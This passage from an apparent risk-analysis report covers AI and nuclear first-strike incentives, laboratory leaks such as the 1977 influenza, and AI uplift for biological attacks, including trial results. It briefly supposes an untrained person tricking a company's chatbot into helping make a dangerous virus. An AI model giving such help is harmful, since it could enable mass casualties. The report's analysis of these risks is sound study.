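| A first strike would destroy 50% of the rival's weapons | 150 | 300 | 53% |
| It would destroy 90% | 30 | 300 | 13% |
| It would destroy 99% | 3 | 300 | 4% |
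| It would destroy 90%, and missile defences could stop 25 more | 5 | 275 | 5% |
| It would destroy 90%, but hits after the thirtieth add nothing to the loss | 30 | 30 that matter | Never |

The fourth row shows why missile defence can alarm a rival. A system that stops 25 missiles is almost useless against an attack by 300, but it could stop most of the 30 that survived a first strike.

The last row reflects a long dispute. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) summarises the theory of mutual assured destruction (MAD), which holds that tens or low hundreds of weapons could destroy a society. If so, destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves very little. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) discusses attempting damage limitation once all-out war has begun. At that point *p* is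 close to 100%, and destroying whatever one can makes more sense. But forces built for that purpose also exist in peacetime, when a rival has to wonder whether they are meant for a first strike.

In the calculation *p* is fixed, but in a crisis each side's preparations raise the other's estimate of it. According to Glaser, Cold War analysts thought all-out nuclear war was most likely to begin when one country believed the other was preparing a large attack and struck first to protect itself. That belief might be mistaken, and a launch ordered on false information raises separate classification problems.

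### Finding and destroying hidden weapons

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues in detail that AI could make a disarming strike possible. The attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against nuclear use. Pimpale argues that such a strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build.

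In missile defence, the outcome depends heavily on that number. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can always overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000, the defence would win. A tenfold cut would only make the two costs equal.

Even a tenfold reduction is ambitious. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, such as factory work and materials, by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale expects some savings there, because a satellite component that costs over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, but nobody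 has yet shown savings on the scale needed.

The evidence on detection is mixed:

- **Bombers:** Ukraine launched its June 2025 drone attack on Russian bomber bases from civilian trucks parked nearby, as Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. The attack showed that cheap drones can reach nuclear forces deep inside a country, but the aircraft were standing at known bases.
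- **Mobile launchers:** Winter-Levy calls the search of satellite images a proven use of AI, but tracking every launcher through a crisis is a projection. The owner can move launchers at night, cover roads with netting and build decoys.
- **Submarines:** The United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters, but never well enough for a disarming strike. Pimpale proposes satellites that detect surface wakes by radar, or submarines themselves by laser to a depth of 200 metres in clear weather, with underwater drones to follow them. Winter-Levy replies that seawater is almost opaque to electromagnetic radiation, which includes laser light, and that the ocean would need an enormous number of drones. One missed submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.
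- **Command networks:** Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that AI can find software vulnerabilities. Using them to silence a nuclear command system is another matter, because an attacker cannot test the malware on the real network without risking discovery. Some bunkers are also 700 metres underground. Even success might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry sealed instructions for use if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch automatically in similar circumstances.

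No one can rehearse the whole attack, so a leader would have to rely on the software's estimate of its own accuracy. The software's mistakes might be correlated, since one good decoy design could fool it about every launcher at once. Suppose the strike destroys all 300 of the rival's weapons if the software has not been deceived, and none if it has. A leader who puts the chance of deception at 10% expects an average of 30 hits in return. A leader who puts it at 1% expects three, and the break-even point falls from 13% to 4%, although the weapons on both sides are the same.

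Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, doubts that a president would accept a claim to have found all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would be risking the country on a system that had never faced a real test.

### Fear of falling behind for good

A state may also attack because it expects to be much weaker later, even if it sees no attack coming. Strategists call this preventive war, as opposed to pre-emption. The rival's growing power adds another expected loss from waiting, *F*, so the condition becomes R + C < (p × W) + F.

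In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would develop new weapons so quickly that it might gain a permanent monopoly on power. Fear of this could lead rivals to act first. During the Cold War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

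Neither attack happened. The United States also refrained from attacking the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate such a strike and to their wish not to start another war.

In the earlier example, with a 90% effective strike and a 5% chance of attack, a leader can expect 40 nuclear hits after striking first and 15 after waiting. *F* would have to exceed 25 to make striking first the better choice. A leader who thought permanent domination 50% likely would have to consider it worse than 50 nuclear hits. Sabotaging the rival's data centres would also slow its progress with much less harm, so fear of its AI is more likely to lead to nuclear war through escalation than through an immediate nuclear strike.

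*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) offers a reason to take the fear seriously anyway. In its model, two players race to deploy human-level AI, and a failure by either ruins both. Since both suffer the ruin whoever moves first, it does not affect their decision about when to deploy, and a worse potential disaster does not slow the race. This result depends on the loser of the race getting almost nothing. It applies poorly to a nuclear first strike, because a leader who waits may avoid war altogether. A leader convinced that war was certain and would destroy the country whoever struck first would lose that reason for restraint.

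Karl Mueller points out in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that this fear, like fear of a rival's tracking software, does not have to be accurate. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the danger is greatest during a long period when nobody knows how advanced a rival's AI is, and that faster, more open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because racing encourages countries and companies to neglect safety.

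### Does AI weaken or strengthen deterrence?

The best argument that AI weakens deterrence is that software can improve faster than nuclear forces can adapt. A country could use better software to learn more from satellite images it already collects, and its rivals might not notice. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class submarine, which shipyards began building in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A country that learned its submarines had become visible could therefore remain vulnerable for years.

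The best argument on the other side is that the attacker has a much harder task than the defender. The attacker must destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once, while the defender needs only a few of them to survive and can protect them with cheap measures such as netting and decoys. James Fearon makes a similar case in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes a nuclear rivalry that now has three main powers, so an attacker that used up much of its arsenal on one rival would also be more exposed to the other.

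Some writers think AI could strengthen deterrence. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from Perry World House, discusses the work of Edward Geist, who expects AI to improve deception and so act as a "fog of war machine" that protects hidden weapons. Payne cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because leaders have less control over whether to carry them out. This is dangerous because leaders would also have less control if the system made a mistake.

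Ford, a former American arms control official, sees a benefit in software that helps a president adapt prepared strike plans within minutes, for example to spare certain targets. Such software could prevent needless deaths and make a limited response more credible, but it could also make limited nuclear use easier to choose.

For the largest arsenals, the evidence currently favours those who think deterrence will hold. Glaser, introducing a set of studies on submarines, mobile missiles, command systems and missile defence, concludes that American prospects for damage limitation are "poor and declining". This evidence is a less reliable guide to the 2030s. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress in AI could change their conclusion, although an attacker would still need time to build equipment and reorganise its forces.

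Deterrence could also survive but become more dangerous. Winter-Levy warns that states might protect their weapons by driving mobile launchers faster or letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. Both measures would make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of accidents.

### Proliferation and nuclear terrorism

AI could help more states or groups acquire nuclear weapons, but it would help least with the hardest step, obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think a terrorist group might be able to build a crude bomb using information already public. Better technical advice therefore matters less than if knowledge were the main obstacle. The group would still need the material, which governments protect with guards, physical barriers and cyber defences.

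Specialists in discussions held in 2025 expected AI to help mainly with choosing a weakly protected site and planning an attack on it. A model could combine public records that are too long and technical for most people to use. It might also help with cyberattacks, although stealing material from the best-protected sites would probably still require someone to get inside. Some participants doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can also search large amounts of data.

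States have more ways to obtain fissile material, since they can build enrichment plants or reactors. AI could speed up the engineering, but building them would still take time and money. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and found that new technology may also reduce confidence in detecting secret weapons programmes. Fearon worries more about AI giving small groups biological, chemical and radiological weapons, none of which requires a nuclear explosion.

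Threats of retaliation work poorly against such groups, so guarding and reducing stocks of nuclear material is a better defence, and it works whether or not the group has help from AI.

### Changing the calculation

Remedies for accidents and misunderstandings mostly give leaders more accurate information. They do little to stop a leader who understands the situation and still prefers to attack, and accurate information about hidden weapons could encourage such a leader. Preventing deliberate use means changing what the leader expects to gain or lose.

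Survivable forces do this by raising *R*, the damage from retaliation. If the rival in the example made its weapons harder to find, so that 60 survived instead of 30, the break-even point would rise from 13% to 23%. Doubling the arsenal to 600 equally vulnerable weapons would also leave 60 weapons after an attack, but the break-even point would fall to 12% because waiting would become more dangerous too. By this measure, making weapons harder to find discourages a pre-emptive attack more than building more of them does.

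Reassurance lowers *p*, the leader's estimate of the probability that the rival will attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. But rivals would have to be confident that the restriction was real, and an operator might trick the system into detecting an attack that had not happened. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using controls built into AI hardware to help a state show that its AI development will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents.

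Arms limits can restrict the equipment that makes a first strike look attractive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that secure second-strike forces made several Cold War agreements possible, including the treaty that limited missile defences. Pimpale suggests that a modern treaty could cap interceptors, satellite constellations or the computing power used for military research. Inspectors could count the first two fairly easily. But a country that is ahead has little reason to accept limits that mainly help its rival.

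AI itself is harder to limit because its civilian and military uses are often identical. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This might persuade a worried state that it had an alternative to war, but the rival might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Resilience has the advantage that a state can start building it without its rival's agreement, for example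 by protecting its command networks and making its submarines quieter.

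## Biological accidents and research with unforeseen dangers

A biological catastrophe can happen without a rival or a crisis, because a pathogen that leaves a laboratory can spread from person to person without anyone making another decision. A nuclear war, by contrast, requires somebody to fire a weapon, even if only by mistake.

In a biological accident, a procedure or a piece of equipment fails, and an infectious agent infects a worker or escapes. In the inadvertent case, competent, well-intentioned research goes to plan but produces a dangerous organism or knowledge that others could misuse. A state escalates inadvertently when it doesn't realize its rival will see an action as crossing a threshold, whereas a biologist may fail to consider a question about nature, such as whether a vaccine still works against an altered virus.

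Biosafety is protection against the unintended release of biological agents, and biosecurity is protection against their theft or misuse. Good biosafety prevents accidents, but publishing an experiment's results can be dangerous even if nothing escapes from the lab.

### How agents escape

Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 infected people in the wider community and 29 caused deaths. The table gives four well-documented examples.

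| Incident | What went wrong | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, western United States, 1955 | Cutter Laboratories released vaccine that contained live virus | 164 people severely paralysed, 10 deaths |
| SARS, Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, 2003–04 | Contaminated samples, a badly cleaned spill and poor inactivation of the virus | 13 infections, one death |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, England, 2007 | A damaged pipe leaked contaminated waste water | 278 animals infected, 1,578 culled, about £200 million in losses |
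| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, China, 2019 | A vaccine plant used expired disinfectant, and contaminated gas drifted over the area | 10,528 people infected, no reported deaths |

In several of these incidents, people handled a dangerous agent believing it was safer. Cutter's vaccine had passed the required safety tests. The infected student in Singapore was working on West Nile virus and did not know that SARS virus had contaminated the samples. In Beijing, a student reportedly failed to inactivate a SARS sample properly and contaminated a microscope room, where a second student caught the disease. Workers choose precautions based on what they think they are handling, so even careful handling can fail if they are mistaken.

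Others involved neglect. Managers at Pirbright knew about the damaged pipework but left it unrepaired until the disease appeared on nearby farms.

### How often it happens

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) published the most detailed recent survey, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They found 309 infections among laboratory staff and students, eight of them fatal, and counted 16 escapes separately. Half the infections were of one common type of salmonella, many of them from a single outbreak linked to American teaching and clinical laboratories. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. Most escapes infected nobody, but the one in Lanzhou caused about 34 times as many infections as all 309 among staff and students.

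These totals depend heavily on who reports. The United States accounts for 77% of the infections, which probably reflects its openness in reporting more than conditions in its laboratories. The survey lists three infections in Canada over the whole period, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022), written by staff of Canada's public health agency, describes nine incidents in those six years alone. The worldwide survey therefore missed at least six in a country that keeps good records.

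A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. That is more than twice the earlier total. Three extra years can hardly explain the difference, so most of it presumably comes from what the reviewers searched and counted. Even the number of SARS escapes depends on the counting method. Blacksell and colleagues count three, one for each place, while the 2026 history of outbreaks counts six because it treats four infections at the Beijing institute separately.

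Nobody knows how many people worked with pathogens or for how many hours, so none of these figures gives a rate. They show that accidents recur even in well-equipped laboratories, but not whether the work is becoming safer.

### The influenza strain of 1977

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northeast China, and it soon spread to the Soviet Union and then around the world. H1N1 had stopped circulating in people twenty years earlier, and the new outbreak mostly affected people too young to have been exposed to it before. It was mild for a pandemic strain, though estimates of the death toll vary widely.

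The virus had hardly changed since about 1950. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared one of its surface proteins with the same protein in old strains and found only four differences among 566 amino acids. Influenza normally changes much faster, so somebody had almost certainly kept the virus in a freezer. How it got out is less clear, and the three main explanations belong to different categories.

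A laboratory accident is now the most commonly cited explanation. Many samples of the virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that usually results from laboratory work. But researchers isolated almost identical viruses in three parts of China at nearly the same time, which is hard to explain by a single leak. The World Health Organization (WHO) also ruled out an accident at the time, although it relied on assurances from the Soviet and Chinese laboratories themselves.

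Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is the most likely source of the 1977 virus. Soviet and Chinese scientists had tested live influenza vaccines for years, and a swine flu outbreak at an American army base in 1976 had renewed interest in H1N1. A leading Chinese virologist later told a colleague that the 1977 virus came from trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. If so, the case was inadvertent, because the researchers meant to infect the recruits but nobody else. If they instead gave people a vaccine that they wrongly believed they had weakened enough, the case was closer to the Cutter accident.

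The third possibility is a deliberate release. The Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme, and the virus hit people of military age hardest, making 76% of the cadets at the US Air Force Academy ill within nine days. However, experts do not think the programme seriously pursued influenza as a weapon, and a mild virus that also infected Soviet citizens would have been a strange choice.

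A vaccine trial best fits the evidence about the origin of the 1977 flu pandemic, but nobody can rule out a laboratory accident without laboratory records. Rozo and Gronvall say that the trial explanation makes the pandemic less relevant to the dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities such as easier spread. That is fair for laboratory leaks, but the pandemic still matters for catastrophic risk in general because well-meant medical research may have started it.

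*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts a warning from April 1976, when experts meeting at the WHO urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the swine flu strain because the vaccine virus might spread. The article also describes a near miss in 2005, when laboratories in 18 countries received test kits containing H2N2, another influenza virus that no longer circulates in people.

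An unchanged genome is strong evidence that a virus was stored in a freezer, but it can mislead. In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a strain in a local laboratory's diagnostic reagents, so many investigators concluded that it had escaped from there. But nearly unchanged virus caused more outbreaks between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with it, and some of the investigators began to reconsider.

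### The mousepox experiment

In the clearest inadvertent case, from 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus.

The danger came from what the researchers had learned. Nothing had escaped, and they had done what they set out to do. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses the case to illustrate an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information.

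The Australian government allowed the paper to be published largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics replied that publishing ways to manipulate a virus that kills 30% of those it infects could only endanger society. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on smallpox drugs.

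Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have tried the experiment. If they were right, the researchers were less careful, but the case would still be inadvertent because the category depends on what the researchers intended. If a terrorist later used the paper, the attack would be deliberate, but the publication would still be inadvertent. Reviewers could have intervened in the publication, while police and intelligence services would have to stop the attack.

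In the influenza experiments of 2011, by contrast, the researchers foresaw the danger. Two teams set out to learn whether H5N1 bird flu could become contagious among mammals, and showed that it could. They intended to create the hazard but not to cause a catastrophe. They argued that knowing which mutations to look for would help health agencies spot a dangerous strain in nature. Opponents thought the teams were creating a risk that might never have arisen otherwise.

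### Laboratories that AI helps to run

AI can operate laboratory equipment, plan experiments or design biological sequences in this work. The historical cases did not involve AI, so most of what follows is reasoning by analogy.

Automation should protect laboratory staff. A robot cannot be infected by a needle or a splash, and it does not skip steps when short of time, as the Taiwanese researcher did when cleaning up the SARS spill before a flight. But a robot would still have processed the contaminated samples in Singapore as the label directed, and it would not have prevented the leak from the pipe at Pirbright.

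Automation also increases the number of experiments. Suppose a laboratory does 1,000 risky experiments a year and makes a serious error in one out of 10,000, or once every ten years on average. If robots make each experiment ten times safer but allow 100 times as many, the laboratory will average one serious error a year. A single mistake in a shared procedure, such as an ineffective disinfection step, could also affect every experiment that uses it.

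The people who remain may be less able to notice such mistakes. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) lists deskilling and less familiarity with day-to-day operations among the ways AI can disrupt complex systems. For example, a technician who has watched a robot work correctly for two years may not recognise the first sign of a failed filter.

AI agents can already plan experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, using each round of results to plan the next. This cut the cost of producing a test protein by about 40%. The reactions contained no living cells, so they posed little danger of infection. People still handled the reagents. Software checked that the equipment could carry out each design before it ran, but that kind of check would not stop a dangerous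 experiment that the equipment could carry out.

An AI agent with a narrow goal could repeat the unexpected mousepox result. If its owners told it to find the virus that best controls a pest, it might choose one that also defeats a vaccine, and nobody would notice unless someone had thought to test for that. The case would be inadvertent if the owners had approved the experiment, and accidental if a fault had made the robot carry out a different one.

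Biological design models work on DNA or proteins much as language models work on text. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using such models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. About 300 designs yielded 16 working viruses, a success rate of around 5%. The models were therefore useful, but their users could not tell in advance which designs would work. Predicting an unwanted property that they were not looking for would presumably be even harder.

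The models' developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. This makes a model less likely to produce a human virus by mistake. However, it also makes the model poorly suited to detecting designs that resemble one, so somebody has to check the designs with a different tool.

For biological design work in general, the Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, approval that becomes stricter as the risk rises, and logs that auditors can inspect. Logs would be especially useful after an accident, because investigators could see whether the error lay in the design, the instructions or the machine.

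### Does biology have an equivalent of escalation?

A growing outbreak is not escalation in the strategic sense, because a virus does not set thresholds or respond to signals, but governments can still misread each other. For example, a state that wants vaccines against dangerous diseases has to grow the organisms that cause them, and a rival may see this work as a weapons programme.

It is sometimes reasonable to suspect that a vaccine plant is hiding weapons research. According to Rozo and Gronvall, one Soviet factory made influenza vaccine above ground while scientists studied plague as a weapon in guarded rooms underneath.

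Defensive concern about a weapon can also encourage a rival to develop it, even when the rival hasn't misread that concern. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that they must be useful and began developing them. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. In both cases, one side sought biological weapons partly because of something the other had done to protect itself, which is close to inadvertent escalation. But these programmes took years to develop, whereas leaders in a nuclear crisis may have only minutes to act.

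A death in Siberia shows how suspicion of a laboratory accident can begin. On 2 October 2026 a 28-year-old worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk died of pneumonia, and the authorities quarantined about 200 people. Reuters' *What do we know about plague institute lab worker's death in Russia?* (2026) found no public evidence for rumours of a dropped test tube or an infection abroad. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan said they were tightening border precautions, and the US secretary of state called for more information. More than three weeks later, Russia still denied any laboratory incident but had not disclosed the cause of the pneumonia (Young, *Russia's plague lab mystery*, 2026).

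*Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) explains that Russia's anti-plague institutes have prevented outbreaks but also supported the Soviet weapons programme. Foreign governments therefore have some reason to distrust Russia's denial, even if it is true. After the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow took thirteen years to admit the accident.

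A natural outbreak could also lead to a false accusation. Dhawan and colleagues reviewed outbreaks and listed warning signs, such as an unusual strain or an odd location, that should prompt investigators to consider a laboratory origin. They drew these signs from seven outbreaks they had already linked to laboratories, so the list does not show how often natural outbreaks have the same signs.

Because most outbreaks are natural, even a fairly accurate test for unnatural origins could give mostly false alarms, as with missile warnings. The review rightly presents its criteria as a way to form hypotheses and not as proof, including when it applies them to COVID-19. A WHO advisory group considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation for that pandemic, but it cannot exclude a laboratory incident because it did not receive all the information it requested.

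In the late 1970s, Western scientists avoided discussing whether the influenza strain came from a laboratory because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese colleagues. This may have helped relations, but it also delayed open discussion of what had gone wrong.

### Safety rules, review and reporting

Ordinary biosafety would have prevented many of the known accidents. Laboratories need trained staff, working equipment, and tests to confirm that samples are correctly labeled and that inactivation has worked. Automated laboratories need the same tests, which should not rely on the software that planned the experiment. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* argues for common international standards because an escape from one poorly run laboratory can affect every country.

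Biosafety rules do little to control dangerous knowledge, so research that might produce it needs review before it begins. Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much the result would add to what is already public, and whether it would supply the information an attacker would find hardest to discover. Reviewers who wait until publication have fewer good options, because a public argument about suppressing a paper draws attention to its contents.

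Secrecy also has drawbacks. In 2013 researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they thought was a new botulinum toxin, because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. That made it harder for others to develop an antitoxin. When more laboratories eventually received the organism, their tests contradicted the original finding about antitoxins.

Review also has gaps. American rules apply mainly to government-funded research, which is now less than half of life-science spending, according to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*. A pharmaceutical company paid scientists to construct horsepox, another relative of smallpox, outside those rules. Lists of forbidden organisms and experiments miss dangers that nobody foresaw, and an AI agent can propose experiments faster than a committee can read them. A committee could instead approve a range of experiments in advance and require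 the agent to stop if a result falls outside that range.

Blacksell and colleagues want formal worldwide reporting of infections and escapes, with an investigation into the cause of each. But a laboratory that reports an accident may lose its funding or reputation, and may suffer nothing if it stays silent. Animal health offers a partial model. Countries can face fines and trade bans if they are slow to report a livestock disease, and the 2026 review of outbreaks suggests that this is one reason the Pirbright outbreak produced little misinformation. There is no comparable penalty for reporting human disease late. A similar system for laboratories would have to punish concealment more heavily than the accident itself, or it would give managers another reason to say nothing.

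## Misuse of biological AI tools and deliberate biological attack

Some people have wanted to cause an epidemic, and AI could help future attackers plan an attack or do the laboratory work. How much it would help depends on who they are. Someone with little training might misuse a chatbot that a company built for students and scientists. A terrorist group might have its own biologists, money and laboratory. A state weapons programme might employ thousands of people and train its own AI models.

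### Two labels for one attack

Suppose someone with no scientific training tricks a company's chatbot into helping to make a dangerous virus. This is third-party exploitation of the company's system, because an outsider has used the chatbot for a purpose the company forbids, as spies and thieves have done with hijacked AI agents. It is also deliberate use by the attacker, who controls the virus and chooses to release it to kill people. Both labels are correct because the category depends on whose system is being considered, the company's chatbot or the attacker's virus.

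An attack by an expert group that consults the same chatbot gets the same two labels, although the chatbot matters less because the group could do much of the work without it. If the group downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, no company controls that copy, and the attack is deliberate from either side. The same goes for a state that trains its own model. But state scientists who log in to a foreign company's service are outsiders to that company.

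Whether an attack is classified from the AI company's side or the attacker's matters because each points to different people who could stop it. The company can refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't search a laboratory. The police can, but they may not know about the attacker until the company tells them.

A company often can't tell what a user wants. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked several uses of its Claude models that could have supported biological weapons. One was a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to make it spread more easily and evade immunity (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a foreign military laboratory was behind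 one case involving a mosquito-borne virus, possibly the same one.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate. The case would count as well-meant research that creates unforeseen dangers if the scientists wanted a vaccine, but as deliberate use by a state if they wanted a weapon. Anthropic could refuse without knowing their aim, but a government would need to know it to decide how to respond.

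The three kinds of attacker also overlap. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Qi Haotian points out that AI models, data and skilled people move between governments, companies and private users. For example, a terrorist group might recruit a former state scientist, or a state might secretly help a group it could later disown.

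### Aum Shinrikyo and the problem of practical skill

An attacker has to make a plan, obtain an organism or toxin, produce enough of it, and release it in a way that harms people, all without getting caught. Written instructions help with some of this, but much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practicing or watching others and struggle to put it into words. For example, a beginner following instructions may not notice that a dish of cells is unhealthy, even when an experienced technician can see it.

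The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a group that had the intention and the money but not the skill. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, including science graduates, and a trained virologist led its biological work. Members tried to make botulinum toxin and released what they had made around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. In 1993 they released anthrax bacteria in the city, with no known infections. Scientists later matched the bacteria to a strain used in animal vaccines, which is nearly harmless to people.

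The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, it used sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

People draw opposite conclusions about AI from Aum's history. If the cult failed because its members lacked practical knowledge, a patient expert adviser might have enabled them to succeed, and AI now offers something close to one. But the cult was also secretive, impatient and devoted to an erratic leader, and a chatbot would not have changed that. Its members might have ignored good advice or never asked the right question. Both explanations are plausible, so Aum's failure offers only limited reassurance about a better-run group with access to AI.

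State programmes overcame the skill problem by employing large numbers of specialists for years. The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of staff. AI would probably add less to such a programme's work on known diseases, where the state already has experts, than to its work on new ones.

How much AI raises the risk of a biological attack depends on which stages it helps with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, a 20% chance of obtaining what it needs, a 10% chance of producing the weapon and a 20% chance of releasing it effectively. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. An AI system that guaranteed a workable plan would only double this, to 0.4%. One that doubled the chance of success at every stage would multiply it by 16, to 3.2%. Evidence that AI improves written plans is therefore much less worrying than evidence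 that it improves people's laboratory work.

### What the trials have found

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with other available tools. Tests of the AI alone do not measure uplift. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions, and a beginner might not know what to ask.

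*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked through five tasks in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received safety training but no technical guidance, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

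Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. AI did seem to help with growing cells. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

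The trial is less reassuring than its headline suggests, because only nine people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

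The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that beginners would have struggled to notice. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much of the skill is easier to show than to describe.

A real attacker would face some difficulties that the trial removed. The researchers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. In other ways the trial may understate the danger. A determined group could practise for longer than eight weeks and hire someone with training, and it would now have access to much better models.

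Other trials measured quite different things. Most of the trials in the table come from a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Trial | Participants | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
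| Pilot laboratory trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, but too few people to be sure |
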